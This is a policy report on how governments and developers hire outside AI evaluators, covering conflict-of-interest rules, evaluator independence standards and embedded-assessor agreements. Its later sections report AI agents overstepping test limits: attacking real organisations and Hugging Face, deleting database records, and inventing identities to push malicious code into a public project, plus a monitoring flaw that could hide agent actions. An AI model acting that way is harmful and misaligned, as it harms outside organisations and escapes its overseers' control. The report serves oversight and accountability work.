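Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires a department to prepare a conflicts assessment before it advertises a contract. Officials must list the conflicts they have found and explain how they will deal with them. They must also address situations that might lead a reasonable person to suspect a conflict where none exists. The department has to keep the assessment up to date and confirm in its later public notices that it has done so. If a conflict gives a bidder an unfair advantage that the department cannot remove, the department must exclude the bidder.

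The Act mainly concerns people on the buyer's side who can influence the purchase, such as officials, ministers and outside advisers. A DSIT official who owned shares in a company bidding to write AISI's tests would have a conflict. Deloitte's work on a test for Anthropic would probably not be a conflict in itself, even if AISI used Deloitte's chemistry questions to test Anthropic's models.

DSIT can fill this gap through the contract. The government's standard terms normally require suppliers to avoid conflicts of interest, report any that arise, and let the buyer end the contract if they cannot resolve one. These duties are general, so AISI would still need to say whether working for a developer counts as a conflict.

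The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs the Commission's spending, deals with this problem more directly. Besides its rules for officials, it covers bidders with "professional conflicting interests", meaning other work that could stop them from doing the job impartially. The Commission can reject such a bidder even if nobody on its own staff has a conflict.

The Commission has been criticised for applying this rule too leniently. In 2020 it hired BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how to include environmental and social goals in banking rules. BlackRock invests in banks and in many companies that those rules might affect. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, concluded that the Commission should have examined the conflict more rigorously. She also thought the regulation gave officials too little guidance. The EU revised the regulation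 in 2024.

It is unclear how the Commission assessed SecureBio's work for developers before it chose the Lot 1 group. The Commission's standard contracts require suppliers to report conflicts of interest as they arise, and officials can ask for further safeguards. Under a framework contract, officials can also withhold a particular order, so the Commission could use SecureBio for a general virology test but choose someone else to assess a model made by one of SecureBio's clients.

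The AI Act sets a stricter standard for experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. They must meet the criteria in Article 68, which the Act uses mainly for its scientific panel. These criteria require relevant technical knowledge, the ability to work carefully and objectively, and independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

Under the American rules, SecureBio could stay out of decisions about OpenAI and still judge a Google model. If the word "any" in Article 68 is read strictly, a paid contract with OpenAI would prevent SecureBio's staff from judging either company's models. On a looser reading, independence would mean that no developer can control or influence an expert's conclusions, and SecureBio could point to its rules on funding and publication. Article 68 does not specify which kinds of payment are compatible with independence.

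The strict reading would make an evaluation easier to defend in court, but it might leave the Commission with mostly academics and government scientists, few of whom have tested an unreleased frontier model. The looser reading would provide more experienced evaluators, but it would also give a developer facing a fine another argument against it. As a compromise, the Commission could bar experts who received income from developers in the past two years from signing the evaluation, but let them help prepare the tests.

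Members of the scientific panel must also publish a declaration of their interests. The Act does not clearly extend this duty to outside experts the Commission appoints for a single evaluation. It would be odd for a panel member who comments on a test to disclose more than the person who ran it, so the Commission should require the same declaration from both.

### Conflict clauses in practice

NIST's public notice for the chemical and biological agreements contains no specific conflict-of-interest clause. The attached request for quotations, where officials would normally put one, may contain it. It is also unclear whether the Commission added anything to the standard terms in its six-lot tender, such as a request that bidders name their developer clients.

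It is also unclear whether Britain, the United States or the Commission has ever excluded an AI evaluator because of a conflict or required one to set up a firewall. Outsiders might not know if they had, because an American official can record the decision in the contract file, and a British department must confirm that it prepared a conflicts assessment but need not publish it. A government could fix much of this by stating in each published test result which developers paid the supplier in the past two years and who graded the answers.

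## Nonprofit evaluators and their own independence standard

Relying on auditors whom developers choose costs taxpayers very little, because the government buys nothing. These auditors may also see parts of a company that a government tester never does, since some developers now give outside evaluators desks, laptops and access to internal code. But a government without a contract can't set the questions, demand the logs or insist on reading the full report. The conflict-of-interest rules for government suppliers don't apply to these evaluators either, so they have written their own.

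### Who picks and pays the auditor

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Each company picks its own evaluator. It was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

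California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that same month. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they assess, so the developer presumably chooses and pays them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind the laws, has acknowledged that this can create a conflict of interest. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should require embedded evaluators. Illinois has also passed an audit law, so developers may come to need auditors whether or not they keep to the accord.

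A registry, like the licensing plan in Congress, still lets a developer choose the most agreeable qualified auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### METR's funding and personal ties

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In 2026 METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

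METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and relies on donations. RAND (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, had committed about $38 million to a joint project of RAND and METR. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments, roughly seven times CAISI's allocation for a year, though the commitments may cover several years. Money may no longer be METR's main constraint, since Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite what it has raised.

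METR refuses fees from developers but isn't fully independent of them. It gets access to their unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on their products. METR disclosed that both give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported. If OpenAI withdrew this access, METR would still have its donors' funding but would lose access to some of the models it exists to test.

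METR has also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), published by the news site Axios, describes two more ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

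This reply addresses the most serious worry, that an investigator was judging a company that their spouse helped govern, but it doesn't settle how METR should staff its later work on OpenAI. There is no evidence that the marriage affected the investigation, which found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. Under METR's conflict policy, staff should imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would trust it less if they knew the investigator's spouse was on the board.

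*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, makes a broader objection. It argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a "Cleaner Futures" institute with similar ties to oil companies. The comparison makes a fair point about public trust, but it doesn't show that donors have influenced any finding. A donor who fears AI might even prefer an alarming report, which would be a bias in the other direction.

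### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit AI research organisation, have all used it. It runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist on the conditions of the evaluation and possible conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped to write it, describes how it applies the main conditions:

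- Access: the evaluator needs enough time and access for the question it is answering. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters. If its access was too limited, it must tell readers.
- Control: the developer may not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator chooses its own methods.
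- Publication: the evaluator controls the analysis and the text of its own report, and states whether removing confidential information affected its conclusions.
- Disclosure: the evaluator reports its funding, its other conflicts of interest, the settings it used and the versions of the model it tested.

AEF-1 cannot make a developer grant any of this. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release, OpenAI agreed to five business days, although AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. It disclosed this under the standard, so readers could see that the test was rushed. But a developer in a hurry can accept that embarrassment, and evaluators who refused such terms would have no results to publish.

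Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people signed. The signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, private conversations with staff, and a direct line to the board. They also wanted evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

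According to the letter, an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's first embedded partner, the consultancy Accenture, would probably fail this condition because it also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Neither company's press release addressed the overlap.

### Loopholes in the standard

Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1 itself. It describes a hypothetical evaluator named Andy who co-founded an AI company and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds Andy's evaluation organisation. During the evaluation, the sister offers Andy a job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

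He is clearly right that the checklist misses past jobs and job offers. Its question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left OpenAI last month, or who has an offer from OpenAI, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

When METR assessed Anthropic before its planned stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman's link for this goes to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have revealed the talks outside the checklist. He also found that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention this.

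AEF-1 has a general rule that an evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Read broadly, this covers Andy's job offer, his sister's shares and his father's charity. But the person with the conflict decides what is relevant, which is why checklists usually ask specific questions. AEF-1 also addresses direct equity held by a spouse or dependant, but Andy's family conflicts come from his sister and father. The Forum could close most of these gaps by adding a few questions about recent work, job talks and close relatives.

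Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors is partly right. AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so, though it does require the evaluator to disclose a rival's equity stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI hired Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could remain OpenAI's assessor. Bak-Coleman concedes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

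American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could use the same kind of partial recusal.

Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 can't stop evaluators from worrying about future access. Evaluators could ask their donors about investments. The worry about access is much harder to fix, because disclosing it only lets readers know that the evaluator hopes to be invited back. A developer can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason, so even the letter's protections against retaliation may not help. Only a guarantee of access from someone other than the developer would remove the problem.

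People involved in AEF-1 responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to the standard. It is unclear whether the Forum has answered his criticism of the standard's text. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, defended evaluators with industry ties more generally, telling NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. This is a good reason to let such people evaluate models, but it does not justify leaving their recent jobs off the checklist.

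### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. According to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the new agreements may also let assessors see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different stages of training, depending on the task.

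Of the four assessors, Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs, and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

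Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. Six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable.

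Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, although they can suggest names. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees "help you find your blind spots".

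OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But its employees may already be wary of talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, CNBC reported.

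Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for three weeks during training. Apollo asks for the logs, and OpenAI withholds them for security reasons. If OpenAI also declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. It can't report that the monitor was off, so readers wouldn't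 know how serious the missing information was.

These terms are still better than those of a pilot that summer, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, reports that they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not tell them what OpenAI had removed. A government relying on this audit would have had to ask OpenAI for the rest. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

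Anthropic has given METR more freedom. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. But it has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, such as SecureBio, need its permission to publish their results. That requirement is hard to reconcile with AEF-1's condition that evaluators control their own reports.

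| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Contact with staff | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code and documents | Some technical staff | A broad summary; they cannot disclose what OpenAI removed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Material on four agreed claims, for agreed models and periods | Approved employees | Two reports; they can explain how removals affect their conclusions |
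| METR at Anthropic | Nearly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Employees may talk to them as colleagues | Their own assessments; they can say whether removals were justified |
| Lowest level at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | Unclear | Results that Anthropic permits |

These arrangements differ because each developer was willing to offer different terms, and a developer can offer less next year. A government that relies on such reports should therefore read the terms of each evaluation before it reads the findings.

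### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors, though it comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, many industrial plants must hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

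They studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring and paying auditors as before. The new rules made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- Independent engineers made back-checks, which means they revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
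- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. The more accurate audits also led plants to cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants.

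The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. A government that copied only the central payment might get much less of the benefit.

### What would work for AI models

The Gujarat experiment gives a strong reason to distrust a system in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor, even if the auditors seem honest. It can't show how biased AI audits are, because its auditors were commercial firms that reported to a regulator, whereas many AI evaluators are nonprofits that publish under their own names and want to be known for finding problems. Nobody has run a similar experiment on them.

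Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy. CAISI or AISI could repeat a random tenth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the evaluator in advance which tests they would choose. This would work well for a fixed set of questions, where two competent teams should get similar scores. It would work less well for Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion, which has a much less clear right answer than an engineer's measurement of chimney dust, because a second team might find something simply by searching more cleverly.

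Assigning evaluators at random is harder because they aren't interchangeable. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and a virology expert can't take over an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. A government could still choose at random from a short list of qualified evaluators in each subject. This would stop a developer from picking the most lenient of three biology teams, provided that three without serious conflicts of interest exist.

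Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund for evaluators, which the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would help start. An evaluator would then depend less on pleasing any one company. But if the Forum also chose the evaluators, the companies could still act together to avoid the strictest ones, so someone else should choose them.

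A central fund would free evaluators from depending on developers' money, but METR has largely avoided that problem by refusing such money. METR still depends on developers for access, which a fund can't secure if a developer refuses. In Gujarat, the regulator could require an audit and punish a plant that refused one. The AI Office has similar power over developers in Europe, but CAISI does not. The draft bill that would let CAISI license auditors could be extended to let CAISI assign them, guarantee their access and retest a sample of their work.

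## The failures in Irregular's test environments

An outside evaluator can also do damage while testing a model. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organisations during hacking tests. Irregular supplied the test environment in each case. AISI had hired the company in 2024, when it was called Pattern Labs. These were the developers' own tests, not government tests, but governments buy from the same small group of specialists, and part of the problem lay in the arrangements between client and supplier.

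### Four developers and one supplier

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden in a simulated network. Developers switch off some of a model's safeguards for these tests to see everything it can do. Anthropic and OpenAI told their models that they had no internet connection, but the test machines were online, and in a few runs the models attacked real systems.

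Anthropic found the problem by searching the records of its old tests. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, to check for similar incidents. The Hugging Face attack, which METR and Redwood later investigated, did not involve Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

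Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and published its account three days later. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a model had attacked a real website. Meta confirmed a similar case that week. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular said it had alerted the affected developers in late July, so Google had presumably known for about seven weeks.

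Anthropic's first search missed a case because it covered only the tests in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, Anthropic found more transcripts in which models had internet access, including one of a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. In its later assessment, Anthropic also reported that the model in the database case had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in its first account.

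| Developer | When the public learned | What the developer confirmed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, with a fourth incident later | Four incidents in seven runs | A misconfiguration, and a misunderstanding with Irregular |
| OpenAI | 4 August | An attack on one website | A misconfiguration of the test environment |
| Meta | By 7 August | An attack on one company | A misconfiguration by its evaluator |
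| Google | By 18 September | Attacks on three companies | Unintended internet access in Irregular's tests |

The total number of organisations the models reached is unclear, because Irregular has not published a figure and some of the developers may be describing the same victim. Models from at least three of the developers attacked a real organisation whose name matched a fictional target's.

### Irregular's work for governments

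DSIT has hired the company at least twice. The first contract, for a cyber evaluation and advice in early 2024, is in the earlier table of AISI's purchases. Contracts Finder (2024) lists a second at £459,000, from 17 September 2024 to 16 June 2025. This contract is not among the fifteen in the table, and adding it brings the total listed value to about £20.9 million.

In that notice, DSIT asked the company to design evaluations, advise on how to use them and comment on other evaluations. The contract seems to focus more on safeguards. PublicTechnology, which quoted the contract, reported that Pattern Labs would write new attacks on AI systems and protections against them, along with sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Pattern Labs' team would meet an AISI researcher once a week. The contract ran for six months with a possible three-month extension, so the nine months in the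 notice, and perhaps the £459,000, include the possible extension.

Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes the company as a partner to "governmental institutions, such as the UK government", in vetting models' abilities in cyber operations. It names no other government, and it is unclear whether Irregular has worked for any others. Both known British contracts were due to end before January 2026, when the earliest known incident occurred, and there is no evidence that AISI used the faulty environment.

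### How one mistake reached four clients

Anthropic wrote a prompt telling the model it was offline, but the machines Irregular supplied had internet access, and neither company noticed. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, but the companies may have disagreed about more than a setting. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*) that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* leaves the matter unresolved, because it calls the access unintentional but also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test.

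A buyer would need a different remedy in each case. A technical check would have found a connection left open by accident. But if Irregular meant the connection to be open and the client thought it was closed, Irregular's own check would have passed, and only a written agreement about the setting would have revealed the disagreement.

The mistake spread because a specialist has good reasons to reuse an environment. A realistic company network is expensive to build, and developers can compare models more easily when all of them are tested in the same one. But every client then gets the same faults. Irregular's spokesperson described the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

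Having several expert clients should have made the fault easier to find, provided each did its own checks. If each of the four developers had an independent 50% chance of testing the connection before its first run, the chance that all four would miss the fault would be about 6%. But if each assumed that Irregular or another client had already checked, nobody would check, and the number of clients would make no difference. There is no direct evidence of what the developers assumed about one another, but Anthropic has admitted that it relied largely on the configuration of the environment and had no second line of defence.

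The incidents were hard to find by reading transcripts afterwards. Irregular said they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In Anthropic's first review, the rate was about one in 23,500. At that rate, a client who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an incident. Incidents were also hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, most of them on legitimate targets. Checking for the open connection would have been much easier, since someone could have tried to load a web page from the test machine before the first run.

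Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Developers who set such short deadlines leave their supplier little time to check its work, and a government with early access to a model for only a few days could easily do the same to its contractors.

A shared supplier does have one advantage. After Anthropic found the fault, Irregular could warn OpenAI within two days and fix the environment for everyone. If each developer had built its own environment with its own faults, Anthropic's discovery would have helped only Anthropic.

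A government that wants an independent check on a developer's results should therefore ask its supplier whether the developer used the same environment. Two tests can agree because they share a mistake, much as an error in SecureBio's questions could mislead both CAISI and the AI Office.

### What the companies said about responsibility

Anthropic accepted the most responsibility. It wrote that both companies could have checked the connections and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, but said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". At first it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models.

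Its later assessment put more of the blame on the models. Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, varying the evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 still took harmful actions when that evidence was stronger, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. This affects who is responsible, because Irregular supplied the environment but Anthropic trained the model. A supplier could reasonably argue that a well-behaved model would have stopped.

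OpenAI attributed its case to the misconfiguration and promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring and notification. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the result of that review. Meta also blamed its evaluator's misconfiguration but had not released a full incident report when ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* compared the cases in August.

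Google disclosed the least voluntarily. It did not consider the incidents misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, because Gemini had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It also saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly, because they had not harmed the companies. But Irregular and its other clients had been discussing the same fault in public since the summer, so Google's silence gave outsiders the impression that three developers were involved rather than four.

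Irregular published its own statement later in August. It attributed the matching company name to "human oversight" and said it had fixed the problem and made sure the victims were notified. It also said the real site lacked common security measures, which may be true but has little to do with why a test reached it. The statement does not include the total number of incidents or discuss who should pay for the damage.

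Parts of Irregular's statement are hard to reconcile with its clients' disclosures. Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic said its first three incidents each came from a different one. Irregular also said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", though Google did not comment until September. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

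Irregular may have had to protect its clients' secrets. But a government would be in a difficult position if its supplier could not warn it about a dangerous fault until a developer was ready to announce it. The government's contract should allow and require the supplier to report faults it finds while working for anyone else, without naming the other client.

### AISI's incident in its own environment

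AISI had its own failure in the same month, in testing that did not involve Irregular. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to support the request. A human maintainer refused the request. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

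The agents misbehaved in 8% of AISI's runs, compared with far less than 1% of Irregular's. For Mythos 5 alone, the rate was nine runs in 43, or about 21%. The tests were different, so the higher rate doesn't show that AISI was more careless. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because real attackers have it, but had not told them how they were allowed to use it. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so that it appeared impossible to the agent unless it went beyond the intended scope.

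AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. It misjudged a risk it knew about, whereas the clients in the Irregular cases did not know they were taking the risk. Even an institute with excellent staff and no contractors can make AISI's kind of mistake.

AISI detected the problem much faster than Anthropic, which took about three months to find the April incident and at least six to find the January one. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun up to three days earlier, and AISI caught it through general security monitoring, not a system designed to watch the test.

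| | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | AISI's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Was the internet connection intended? | Not by Anthropic | Yes |
| How the tester or client found out | A search of old transcripts | A security alert during the test |
| Time from discovery to publication | Six days for the first three incidents | Seven days |
| Who explained it publicly | Anthropic, then Irregular | AISI |
| Outside review | METR, for an initial eight weeks | METR, with the scope still under discussion in August |

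AISI took longer than Irregular to warn the developers. It detected the incident on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, whereas Irregular had taken two days after hearing from Anthropic. The extra days could have mattered if OpenAI had been running the same model in a similar test elsewhere.

AISI's public account was easier to check than Irregular's. AISI named the models, gave the number of runs and actions, and listed its own errors, partly because it controlled the machines, the logs and the publication. In the Irregular cases, Irregular knew how it had built the environment and the developers knew what they had told their models. Each company published its part when it chose, though a contract could have required a joint account.

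An agency that tests models in-house can still use outside suppliers. AISI had bought cyber ranges from Hack The Box and SpecOpsInc the year before, and it did not say in its summary of the incident who built the two ranges it was comparing.

### Contract terms for containment and liability

Irregular's contracts with the developers are not public, so they may already have covered some of these points. The table lists six contract terms that would have helped assign responsibility, and who has since publicly adopted something similar.

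| Term | What it settles | Adopted since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | What a model may attack, and whether it may use the internet | Anthropic, for outside testers |
| Verified network settings | Who checks the connections before the first run | Anthropic, for outside testers; AISI is adding network controls to its own ranges |
| Logging and monitoring | Who watches each run, and who keeps the records | Anthropic requires monitoring; AISI is introducing it for its own tests |
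| Notification deadlines | How soon each party must warn the others and any victims | OpenAI promised clearer procedures, without announcing a deadline |
| Liability | Who pays for damage to outsiders | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
| Insurance | Whether the party that has to pay will have the money | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |

Anthropic has gone furthest. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation. The tester also confirms that the model can complete the task, which might have prevented part of AISI's problem. Every prompt has to state the boundaries as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as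 a claim about the environment that may be false. A monitor watches each run live and ends it if the model goes out of scope. This could have made a real difference in Anthropic's four incidents, because the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic has resumed outside cyber tests on these terms. The published list doesn't cover how long a tester must keep logs, how quickly it must report an incident or who pays for damage, though individual contracts may.

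Irregular has promised to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its clients and to recheck fictional names before each run. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process. Google said that Irregular had changed its testing processes, but did not describe the changes or any new contract terms. It is unclear what Meta has changed.

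The American government has published advice but imposed no requirements. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test capable AI agents. They include telling agents what is in scope, restricting network access to approved addresses where possible, and building a way to stop an agent quickly. Organisations should also meet any legal duty to report to CISA and voluntarily share incident details with CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

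A list of approved sites still needs checking. In August, the testing firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had found the answers to a test on GitHub. The firm had blocked most of the internet but left GitHub reachable so that the test machine could maintain its software.

The American practices are also ambiguous when two companies share a test, because they define an incident partly by whether an agent broke limits set by its "operator". If the developer writes the prompt and the supplier runs the machines, either could be the operator. A government could resolve this by naming the operator in its contract, but it is unclear whether any government has written this or the other practices into a contract for testing models.

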